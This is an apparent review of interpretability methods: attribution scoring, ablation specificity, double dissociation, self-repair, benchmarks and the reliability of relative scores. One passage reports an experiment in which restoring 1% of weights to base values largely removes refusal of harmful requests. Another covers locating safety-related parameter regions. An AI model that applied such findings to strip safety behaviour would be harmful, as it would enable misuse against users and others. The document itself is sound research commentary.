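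*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested TrackStar on a model fine-tuned on invented facts, so it was known which documents had taught the model each fact. TrackStar found no more than about a third of the right documents in any of the three settings. Averaging over a document's tokens was part of the problem, because only a few tokens carry the fact and the rest dilute their score. The usual loss makes this worse by multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, so a token the model has learned to predict with 99 per cent confidence keeps only a hundredth of its gradient. Removing this factor and counting only each document's top-scoring tokens raised TrackStar's recall by 35 percentage points on average.

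Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also contrast matched sentences. They subtract a training example's influence on a wrong sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on the right one. To check attribution methods, they trained models with and without the sentences that show a given grammatical pattern or fact. Across three methods, including TrackStar, high-influence examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

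### How far the comparison with components goes

An outlier's influence and a component's attribution score are both dot products, so a large change can make up for poor alignment in either. Averaging can also hide the few tokens in a document that state a fact, or the neurons in an MLP block that serve one task. The user also has to decide what counts as common, a choice that Chang and colleagues call somewhat subjective even for TrackStar, where the directions come from the queries.

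The image methods are a weaker guide to comparing tasks in language models than their results suggest. An image classifier scores both classes on the same image, so their attribution maps come from the same activations and differ only in where the backward pass starts. The closest equivalent in a language model is the logit difference, which still gives high scores to components shared across tasks. Comparing two tasks involves different prompts, and their scores don't add up to the same total.

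TrackStar compares many queries, but they all belong to one task, and it shrinks what they have in common to find what is specific to each fact. The same correction, applied unchanged to components, could remove the task's own mechanism along with the components shared across tasks. One would have to compute R_eval from the comparison tasks instead.

Training examples are also easier to discard than components. Removing one mislabelled digit usually does little harm to a model, and thousands of better examples are available to explain a prediction. A language model has far fewer heads and MLP blocks, and it depends on many of the shared ones for almost everything. The examples selected with RelatIF kept about four-fifths of the effect on the target, whereas the task-only components in Li and Subramani's circuits mostly had no more effect than a random set.

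## How to test whether a component serves one task

Removing only the components that aren't shared across tasks will usually do less damage than removing the whole circuit, because it leaves in place the parts the model depends on most. If a researcher judges this smaller set by how much performance drops on the target task, it will look worse than the whole circuit, even if it is more specific to that task.

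### Total and selective damage

Total damage is the accuracy a model loses on the target task when a researcher ablates a set of components. Selective damage is that loss minus the average loss on other tasks. Suppose that ablating a full circuit lowers accuracy by 80 points on the target task and 75 on another, and that ablating only its unshared components lowers accuracy by 30 and 5. The smaller set does much less total damage, but its selective damage is 25 points, compared with 5 for the full circuit. To show that the target task depends on the smaller set, ablating it must also do more damage to the target than ablating a matched random set.

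Most of the task-only sets that Li and Subramani tested also failed on selectivity, because ablating them damaged other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception. Averaged over the models, ablating its task-only set removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks, so ablating a set can still do a great deal of total damage even after its shared components are removed.

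Selective damage compares how ablating one set of components affects several tasks, whereas the specificity gap compares how ablating different circuits affects one task. Both measures can be misleading. Ablating a set may hurt the target task more than other tasks only because the target task is fragile, and ablating a task's own circuit may do more harm than ablating another task's circuit only because the first circuit contains more important components.

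### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain damage, and they look for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A harms only the first of two tasks and damage to region B harms only the second. The classic example is a pair of language disorders. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If only Broca's aphasia existed, the explanation might be that grammatical speech is harder than comprehension and so fails first after any injury. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) applies this example to language models. In stroke patients, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) links errors in the sounds of words to damage in dorsal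 (upper) brain regions and errors of meaning to damage in ventral (lower) ones.

The table shows invented accuracy losses from ablating two sets of components.

| Situation | Ablate A: task 1, task 2 | Ablate B: task 1, task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 is fragile | 40, 5 | 40, 5 |
| A matters more to everything | 40, 40 | 5, 5 |
| Task 1 is fragile and A matters more | 40, 5 | 10, 0 |
| Double dissociation | 40, 0 | 0, 40 |

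A researcher who saw only the losses from ablating A could easily conclude that A is specific to task 1 when task 1 is just more fragile. Suppose both tasks draw on one general resource, and task 1 needs more of it. Whichever ablation removes more of the resource will then do at least as much harm to both tasks as the other ablation does. Ablating A therefore can't harm task 1 more than ablating B does while ablating B harms task 2 more than ablating A does, which is why the last row is the convincing one.

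Han and colleagues' neurons meet this standard for broad domains. Ablating language neurons hurt other language tasks much more than ablating neurons from other domains typically did, and the same pattern held for formal reasoning. Jamaa and colleagues' localizers don't meet it, because the arithmetic units mattered more to theory of mind than the theory-of-mind units did. Bair and colleagues' results provide only half the comparison, since they don't show how the maths heads affect code.

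However, a double dissociation doesn't prove that two tasks use separate mechanisms. Suppose task 1 requires the model to repeat a word from the prompt and task 2 requires it to avoid repeating one. Ablating a head that copies would harm task 1, and ablating a head that suppresses copying would harm task 2, even though both heads adjust the probability of repeating a word.

Different symptoms can also come from overlapping parts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal produces the signs of a particular aphasia. In Pythia-6.9B, on a task about the Cinderella story, the set for Broca's aphasia had 578 heads and the set for Wernicke's had one head, which was among those 578. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damage to attention and damage to MLP blocks lead to different profiles of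 symptoms. A difference in profiles alone is weaker evidence than a double dissociation, because two profiles can differ even if one kind of damage makes every symptom worse than the other does.

### Floors and ceilings

Two ablations can lower accuracy by the same amount even when one does more damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found that accuracy on addition fell by 99 points whether they removed the addition circuit or another task's circuit. This was a floor effect, because once almost every answer is wrong, further damage can't lower accuracy much. The two circuits might be equally important to addition, or removing one might do several times the damage needed to bring accuracy to zero.

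The tasks also differ in how far above chance the model starts. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B gets 96 per cent of additions right but only 57 per cent of Boolean problems, where guessing would give about 50. As long as the damaged model still answers "true" or "false", it can lose only about 7 points on Boolean logic, so almost any harmful ablation will look specific to addition. If it stops producing either word, its accuracy can fall to zero, because Li and Subramani take the most likely token as the model's answer. Accuracy then doesn't separate the loss of logic from the loss of the answer format.

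A ceiling effect can also hide damage from an ablation. All five models complete every name correctly before ablation. If the right name leads by 6 logits and an ablation reduces the lead to 1, accuracy is still 100 per cent. Ablating the neuron circuit for name completion left accuracy on that task unchanged. The neurons may not matter for the task, or ablating them may have reduced the lead without eliminating it.

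Smaller ablations help with floor effects because they leave room for accuracy to fall further. For ceiling effects, researchers can measure the logit difference as a share of its original value on each task, because this shows damage before any answer changes.

Weakening a component in steps also helps. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) pairs each true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. It places every possible value of a neuron on one scale, called the dose. The dose is +1 at the neuron's natural value, 0 halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 at its value on the other statement.

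Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2.5 and one unit of dose is 1.5. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is 2.5 below the midpoint. On the true statement this is a dose of −1.67, beyond the −1 of a complete swap. On the false statement it is +1.67, so the ablated neuron indicates falsehood more strongly than before. Replacing the activation with an average of 3 would give doses of +0.33 and −0.33. Two ablations that look equally thorough can therefore differ greatly in strength, and the same ablation can be stronger on one task than on another.

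In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues found one neuron that accounts for about half of the model's verdict. Swapping its value lowered the summed logit differences for the two statements from 7.78 to 3.67. Because the total was still well above zero, accuracy might have shown much less of this effect. To test specificity, a researcher could gradually reduce a component's contribution and compare the resulting curves for several tasks, instead of comparing two scores that may both be at their minimum.

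### Self-repair

Other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three main name movers in GPT-2 small's name circuit changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

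Backup components can distort a test of specificity in either direction. Suppose removing a shared head would lower scores by 30 points on both addition and name completion, but backups recover 25 of those points on name completion. The measured drops are 30 and 5, so the head looks specific to addition. A head that serves only name completion could look as if it serves no task, because backups compensate for its removal.

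Ordinary attribution scores don't reliably identify the backups, because a backup that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues measure each remaining head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, and rank heads by how much removing the name movers increases that effect. This ranks a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best attribution score from the intact model. The comparison depends on removing the right heads. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was only 40 per cent.

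They also ablated the name movers while freezing the original outputs of the heads they had found, and the logit difference fell sharply. Researchers comparing tasks could use the same control by freezing the likely backups, repeating the ablation, and checking whether the difference between tasks remains.

It isn't settled whether backups really switch on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these components are counterweights, which push against the ablated component all the time and push less when its signal weakens. If so, their contribution should change in a straight line with the dose rather than stay flat and then jump:

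contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what a component contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 downstream neurons and directions in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the ablation could affect followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

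The two accounts can be reconciled. A head with an own contribution of 2 and a γ of −2 contributes nothing at a dose of +1, so it looks dormant in the intact model, but it contributes 2 when the dose falls to 0. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response in Pythia-410M. As it removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copying did so less. But cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups didn't reproduce the response, so at least part of the signal must travel by another route.

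### Models with known circuits

All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to have circuits chosen in advance. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a short program that a compiler can translate into transformer weights, and the other has a simplified name circuit.

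During training, they swapped components' activations for their values on another input. Swapping a component in the intended circuit had to change the output as the program predicted, and swapping any other component had to leave the output the same. The main models passed both checks on every validation example. Attribution methods can then be scored on how well they rank the true components above the rest. Plain EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG was a strong rival to ACDC, the slower search based on exact patching.

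Each of the 86 models performs only one task, so none contains components shared across tasks. The benchmark can test whether a method finds the components a task needs, but not whether a relative score separates task-specific components from shared ones. That would require a model that runs two known programs, with some components used by both and others by only one. The same kind of training could probably produce such a model.

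Training such a model stops the outside components from responding to changes in the input, but they may still make a constant background contribution that the output depends on. Zero ablation removes this contribution, so it could make them look important, just as it can in an ordinary model.

### What MIB measures

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues include a model with a known name circuit, which they trained in much the same way as the models in InterpBench. They measured how often each method ranks a true connection above a false one. A version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, random scoring got 0.44, and exact patching got 0.28. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it also has the usual weakness of testing one connection at a time.

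The true circuit is unknown for the other models in MIB, so there the benchmark measures faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference. Components outside the circuit take their values from the corrupted prompt, so in the empty circuit every component does. If the full model gives +3, the empty circuit −3 and the circuit +1.8, faithfulness is 4.8/6, or 0.8. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and calculate two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it favours components that help the right answer. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it also penalises a circuit that does better than the full model.

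Neither metric measures specificity, because each is computed on a single task. A circuit made up entirely of shared components can get a perfect CMD, and removing those components to make it more specific would probably worsen the score. Using a corrupted prompt as the baseline excludes only some shared components, because the circuit still needs those that respond to the difference between the prompts.

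*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out further weaknesses in CPR. A logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at one circuit size can make up for poor faithfulness at another. Half of the area lies between circuit sizes of 50 and 100 per cent, while circuits of up to 1 per cent account for less than a hundredth of it. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, only because its faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole model.

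### Matryoshka attribution

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues' own method reached first place on the MIB leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Matryoshka attribution learns the scores by training, as follows:

1. Choose a circuit size k at random.
2. Turn the components' current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Blend each component's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, keeping more of the original where the weight is higher.
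4. Adjust the scores to bring the output closer to the right answer, and repeat with a new k.

Because k keeps changing, the method has to learn a ranking that works at every circuit size, with each circuit nested inside the next. It evaluates components together, unlike attribution patching, so it can account for backup components and other interactions.

A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' faithfulness averages about 5.6 across the range of sizes, compared with 1 for the full model. The method is evidently very good at leaving out components that oppose the right answer. This raises CPR, but the resulting circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues therefore add a metric called compactness, which counts right answers and gives small circuits much more weight. Matryoshka attribution beats integrated gradients on compactness or comes close, depending on the kind of component.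 Its rankings differ from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly for MLP blocks, the same components that make circuits for different tasks overlap.

Arora and colleagues' training objective doesn't include other tasks, but they test how well one task's ranking works on another. They rank the components of Llama-3.1-8B on a source task, build circuits from that ranking, and measure the circuits' performance on a target task. Subtraction, addition and a task about months transfer well to one another. Heads L15H13 and L16H21 are near the top of all three rankings, and they also caused most of the damage to plain sums in Bair and colleagues' experiments. A relative score that used the months task for comparison could therefore discard the two best candidates for arithmetic heads.

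Transfer succeeds more often when the two tasks' attribution scores are strongly correlated. Arora and colleagues treat successful transfer as evidence that the scores generalise. A ranking that transfers to related tasks but fails on unrelated ones would be more useful evidence of specificity, since a ranking full of shared components might transfer to every task.

Arora and colleagues come closer to measuring selective damage in an experiment on refusal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines harmful requests, while the base model it was trained from doesn't. They looked for the weight changes responsible, restored 1 per cent of the weights to their base values, and tested the model's other abilities. The table compares the results with those from expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients. A higher score on harmful requests means less refusal, and IFEval tests whether a model follows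 instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| 1% restored, Matryoshka | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| 1% restored, expected gradients | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |

Both methods remove much of the refusal, but expected gradients also lowers the IFEval score by more than a third. MMLU alone would not have revealed this. The search used no examples from the three ability tests, so a method can find fairly selective components without comparison tasks. But the search did reward helpful answers, which may have discouraged changes that damage the model in general.

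### Cross-task patching with a random baseline

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, add a control that transfer tests need. In an October 2026 study, they trained a language model to make choices for fictitious characters, such as which hotel to book, according to hidden weights on price, noise and other attributes, then asked it to report those weights. Some versions reported them accurately and others didn't, although both groups made good choices.

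Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the accurate versions use the same parts for choosing and reporting. Each version has an adapter, a small set of added weight matrices that stores one character's preferences. They ranked an adapter's matrices by attribution on one task, switched on only the top k, and ran the other task. The recovered effect is:

recovery = 1 − (distance from full adapter with k matrices / distance from full adapter with none)

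The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions. For the same recovery, the accurate versions needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones. This is consistent with the attribution scores, whose average cosine similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 in the accurate versions and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, although the two groups overlapped.

The ranking doesn't fully explain why the accurate versions recovered more of the effect, because they also did so when Atkinson and colleagues switched on k matrices at random. The two tasks seem to share weights throughout the adapter, not only in the highest-scoring matrices.

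A test of specificity could use the same design but look for the opposite result. If the top components for addition serve only addition, they should recover no more of an unrelated task than a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Without the random baseline, a researcher could mistake the benefit of keeping any 24 components for evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism.

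## Whether relative scores are reproducible

A researcher who repeats an experiment with new examples should find roughly the same task-specific components. This is harder with relative scores than with absolute ones, because comparing two tasks combines the measurement errors of both.

### Why subtraction adds noise

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that would recur in a new measurement. Suppose the attribution scores of a model's heads have a variance of 1 on each of two tasks, and 0.1 of it is noise from the choice of examples. Each set of scores then has a reliability of 0.9. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, gives the reliability of the difference between two equally variable scores:

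reliability of difference = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If the scores on the two tasks have an average reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, their difference has a reliability of only (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

In this example, 0.8 of each task's variance is shared with the other task, 0.1 is specific to the task, and 0.1 is noise. Subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part and leaves 0.2 of task-specific variance and 0.2 of noise, so the reliability of the relative score is 0.5. With the same noise, the reliability would be 0.8 if the correlation between the tasks were 0.5, and 0.33 if it were 0.85. Relative scores therefore become less reliable as the tasks share more, which is also when researchers need them more.

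Low reliability also means that the highest relative scores are partly due to luck. At a reliability of 0.5, a head that scores 4 above the average is expected to score about 2 above it on new examples.

Psychologists long took such calculations as proof that differences between test scores are unreliable. Williams and Zimmerman argued in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996) that this was too pessimistic. When two scores are equally reliable, the difference between them is least reliable if they also vary equally. If the standard deviation of the target task's scores is three times that of the comparison task's, the reliability in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.81. This is little help with attribution scores, however. The difference is more reliable mainly because it is now nearly the same as the target task's absolute score, with which it has a correlation of 0.96.

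Their more useful point is that the formula assumes the errors in the two scores are independent, so it understates the reliability if they are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the reliability in the example would be 0.75. A researcher might make the errors positively correlated by using the same content in both tasks, such as the same numbers in addition and copying prompts.

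### Split-half tests

A split-half test estimates reliability directly. The researcher divides the examples into two halves at random, computes the scores on each half, and correlates the results. Each half contains only half the data, so this correlation, r, understates the reliability of scores from the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the correction to differences in accuracy. For each question, it compares a model's answers in 20 trials with irrelevant text in the prompt and 20 without it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the lowest split-half correlation of these differences among eight models was 0.60, which the correction raises to 0.75. Differences can therefore be fairly reliable, and when they are, a negative result is informative. The effects of irrelevant text on individual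 questions were almost uncorrelated between models. Noise can't explain this, because a true correlation of 0.30 would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

Attribution scores often vary widely across inputs, even before any subtraction. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) used exact patching to score every connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's score was typically about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

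Averaging over many examples reduces this variation, but small changes in the averages can still change which connections pass a cut-off. Méloux and colleagues resampled each task's examples 100 times and found a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, two of these circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Estimating the scores more accurately may help. Wu and colleagues refined EAP-IG into a method called CEAP, whose circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's under resampling.

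### Reasoning scores minus a baseline

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested whether a contrast can isolate the components that a model uses for reasoning. The purpose was pruning, which shrinks a model by removing its least important parts. Mishra used two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two models of the same sizes that DeepSeek derived from the Qwen2.5 family and trained to reason at length. All four solved GSM8K maths problems by writing out their reasoning before the answer.

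A head's raw importance was the increase in the model's loss on a chosen set of tokens after mean ablation of that head. Scores computed on the final answer's tokens carry little information, because the written reasoning usually contains the answer already and the model only has to copy it, which keeps the loss close to zero. When Mishra pruned heads by these scores, the two smaller models lost 27.6 and 32.2 points more accuracy than when the scores came from the reasoning tokens. The results for the larger models were too variable to show which scores were better. A relative score computed on the answer tokens would also be uninformative, since subtracting a baseline doesn't add the missing information.

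To compute the contrast, Mishra subtracted each head's contribution to a matched baseline without reasoning from its contribution to reasoning. Mishra then tested whether the resulting "reasoning-specific" ranking differed from the ranking by raw importance, using the difference between versions of the same ranking from separate halves of the data as a noise floor. The reasoning-specific ranking differed from the raw ranking about as much as it differed between halves of the data. The divergence was 1.00 times the noise floor for the top 5 per cent of heads, 1.08 times for the top 10 per cent, and 0.97 times for the top 20 per cent.

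A stricter control used the model's own reasoning in shuffled order, which keeps the length and token types the same. Scores on the shuffled text were reproducible, with a split-half correlation of 0.983. Under this control, the specific ranking moved closer to the ranking by raw importance, with their rank correlation rising to 0.509. The overlap ratio for the top heads was 0.71 to 0.79, above the limit of 0.7 Mishra had set in advance for calling the rankings separate.

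Mishra also ablated the MLP neurons that ranked highest on each score and measured how much the loss on the reasoning tokens rose.

| Neurons ablated | Highest reasoning-specific scores | Highest raw importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Ablating random groups of neurons raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085. The reasoning-specific neurons clearly matter to reasoning, but at every size they matter less than the neurons with the highest raw importance. Mishra concludes that reasoning-specific importance cannot be separated from general importance, and that a pruning method should protect the components with the highest raw scores.

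### Single neurons and groups of neurons

Scores for single neurons were not reproducible. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which has 250,880 MLP neurons, ablating one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, but changes as small as rounding errors in the model's arithmetic shifted the loss by about 0.0001. Mishra therefore ablated neurons in groups and compared the groups' scores between two halves of the data.

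| Neurons per group | Split-half rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. Attention heads are much larger units than neurons, and their effects were big enough to measure individually.

Mishra attributes the failure at the level of single neurons to cancellation. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum of the individual effects was negative, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. This shows that the measured effects don't sum to the group's effect, but it is weaker evidence about the neurons' true effects. The individual measurements were smaller than the rounding error, and a slight bias shared by all of them would accumulate over 100 neurons and could make every sum negative.

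Scores that are unreliable for single neurons can still identify a useful set. The neurons in the ablation test were selected by attribution patching, and their individual scores had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with their true ablation effects. Yet ablating the top 1 per cent did far more damage than ablating random neurons. A noisy ranking can put many important neurons near the top, even if their order is mostly chance. This may be how Han and colleagues and Li and Subramani found sets of neurons that were specific to a domain or task.

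### Why a noisy contrast cannot show absence

The difference between the specific ranking and the raw-importance ranking is about equal to the noise floor (a ratio of about 1), which has two possible explanations. The two rankings may be the same apart from noise, as Mishra concludes. Or the specific ranking may be so noisy that no other ranking could differ from it much more than its own repeated estimates differ from each other.

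For example, the top 5 per cent of a model with 336 heads is 17 heads. Suppose the specific rankings from two halves of the data share only four of their top 17 heads, and each shares four with the top 17 by raw importance. The ratio of these overlaps is then 1, although 13 of the 17 heads in each specific ranking are outside the top 17 by raw importance. Some of those 13 could be specific to reasoning, but the data would be too noisy to identify them.

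The shuffled control is better evidence, but not conclusive. The correlation of 0.983 is for the scores on shuffled text, and a difference between two very reliable scores can still be unreliable. If the reasoning scores were equally reliable and had a correlation of 0.97 with the shuffled ones, the difference would have a reliability of only 0.43. A rank correlation of 0.509 with raw importance also allows many heads to rank much higher on one score than on the other. Showing that specific heads are absent would require a contrast that has high split-half reliability and still ranks heads in nearly the same order as raw importance.

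The neuron ablations measure total rather than selective damage to reasoning, so the neurons identified as reasoning-specific could still be more specific to reasoning than those with the highest raw importance. Total damage is arguably the right measure for pruning, where the aim is to preserve reasoning regardless of a component's effect on other tasks. Mishra's advice to protect the components with the highest raw importance could therefore be correct even if reasoning-specific components exist.

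The results on specificity also come from one model family and one kind of reasoning, as Mishra acknowledges. Mathematical reasoning involves reading a problem, tracking quantities and writing fluent text, so a contrast with ordinary text may be too broad to isolate anything. Narrower searches have had more success. For example, Bair and colleagues looked for individual heads whose removal harms maths far more than general ability.

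### Safety-related regions from different datasets

Developers want to know which of a model's parameters support safe behaviour so that they can protect them when adapting the model to a new use. This requires a method that finds much the same set of parameters, or region, whichever dataset a researcher uses. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested published methods by applying each to ten datasets of harmful requests. They measured agreement as the number of parameters in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one.

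They then used the same methods to find the parameters that matter most for ordinary, harmless queries and excluded them from every region. This is the set-difference rule with ordinary queries as the comparison task. The table shows the range of results across models.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
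| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons (rows or columns of weights) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues also examined a method that looks for whole layers, but they couldn't reproduce its original results or find the same layers with different datasets.

Overlap across ten regions is a strict measure, because a parameter counts as shared only if it is in every dataset's region. Suppose 90 per cent of each region is common to all ten and the rest is unique to that region. Any two regions would overlap by 0.82, but all ten would overlap by only 0.47. The values before exclusion are therefore compatible with close agreement between pairs of datasets. They are also far above chance, since ten random selections of 1 per cent of the weights would have almost nothing in common.

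Excluding the same parameters from all ten regions doesn't necessarily reduce their overlap. If 50 parameters are in every region and 50 others are in only some, the overlap is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the exclusion removes 20 of each. If it removes 30 of the common parameters and 10 of the others, the overlap falls to 20/60, or 0.33. The drop after exclusion therefore means that ordinary queries depend disproportionately on the parameters common to all ten regions, so much of the apparent stability came from parameters that the model also uses for harmless requests.

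The remaining parameters might still include a stable core that these methods can't measure well. Li and colleagues present their findings as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency and leave open whether a safety region exists. They suggest that the mechanisms may depend on the input, or that the region may have no precise boundary. Either would be a problem for developers, because protecting the region found with one dataset might miss parameters that matter for other kinds of request.

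The similarity of the datasets also affects the result. Nine of the ten came from the same source. When Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the last of these nine reduced the overlap after exclusion by only 3.3 per cent, so the region seemed stable. When they instead added the dataset from the other source last, the overlap fell by 23.7 per cent. A split-half test has the same limitation, because both halves come from one dataset. It can show that a score is reproducible on a new sample of similar prompts, but not on a different kind of prompt.

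### How to make relative scores more reliable

Using more examples is the simplest remedy. In the case with a reliability of 0.5, doubling the number of examples for both tasks would halve the noise and raise the reliability to 0.67. Reaching 0.9, the reliability of the original absolute scores, would take nine times as many examples.

Absolute scores also benefit from more data. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections that language models use to grade text. For restaurant and shop reviews in Gemma-3-12B, circuits from two halves of the data overlapped by 22.4 per cent with 145 prompt pairs in total and by 46.5 per cent with 500. In *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2026) searched for the least computation that reproduces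 a model's answers about images. The circuit kept 21.7 per cent of the computation with 300 training questions and 13.4 per cent with 10,000. Both circuits matched the model about equally well, so the larger one evidently contained parts that the task didn't need.

Small samples may also explain some failures to find specialised units. Jamaa and colleagues used only ten stories per condition for their theory-of-mind localizer and called for broader sets. *On Emergent Social World Models* used 100 per condition, which cuts the uncertainty of an average to about a third, and did find causal evidence for theory-of-mind units. It also used several new kinds of story and a stricter selection rule, so the larger sample may not be the only reason.

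Coarser units are also more reliable, as Mishra's groups of neurons show. In Gemma-3-27B, Feldhus and colleagues found that only 34 per cent of the connections for judging grammar matched between two halves of the data, compared with 65 per cent of the components. Part of this gain is due to chance, because a model has far fewer components than connections, so two random selections of components would overlap more. But coarser units are less specific, so a reasonable compromise would be the smallest unit whose relative scores pass a split-half test.

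Using several comparison tasks makes relative scores depend less on which ones a researcher chooses. Suppose two researchers study the same target task but use different examples and different comparison tasks. If every task's variance is 0.8 shared, 0.1 specific and 0.1 noise, their relative scores will correlate at only 0.25 when each uses one comparison task. With five each, the correlation rises to 0.42. Adding more tasks alone cannot raise it above 0.5, because the noise in the target scores remains. Using four times as many examples with the five tasks would raise it to 0.67.

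Researchers should also fix their thresholds before they see the results, since the choice can change the conclusion. Under SNIP, the safety regions in Llama-2-7B-Chat overlap by 0.29 if each contains the top 1 per cent of weights and by 0.42 if each contains the top 9 per cent. Li and Subramani's RelP circuits for different tasks overlap by about 0.38 if a component must appear in half of a task's examples, but by almost nothing if it must appear in all of them, so the same scores could be used to argue that the tasks share many components or hardly any. Researchers should choose the attribution method in advance too, because EAP-IG and RelP often select different components for the same task.

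The highest scores are partly due to chance, even when components are selected with a fixed threshold. To avoid this bias, a researcher can select components on one half of the examples and measure their specificity on the other half. The researcher should compute split-half reliability for the relative score rather than for the absolute scores used to calculate it.
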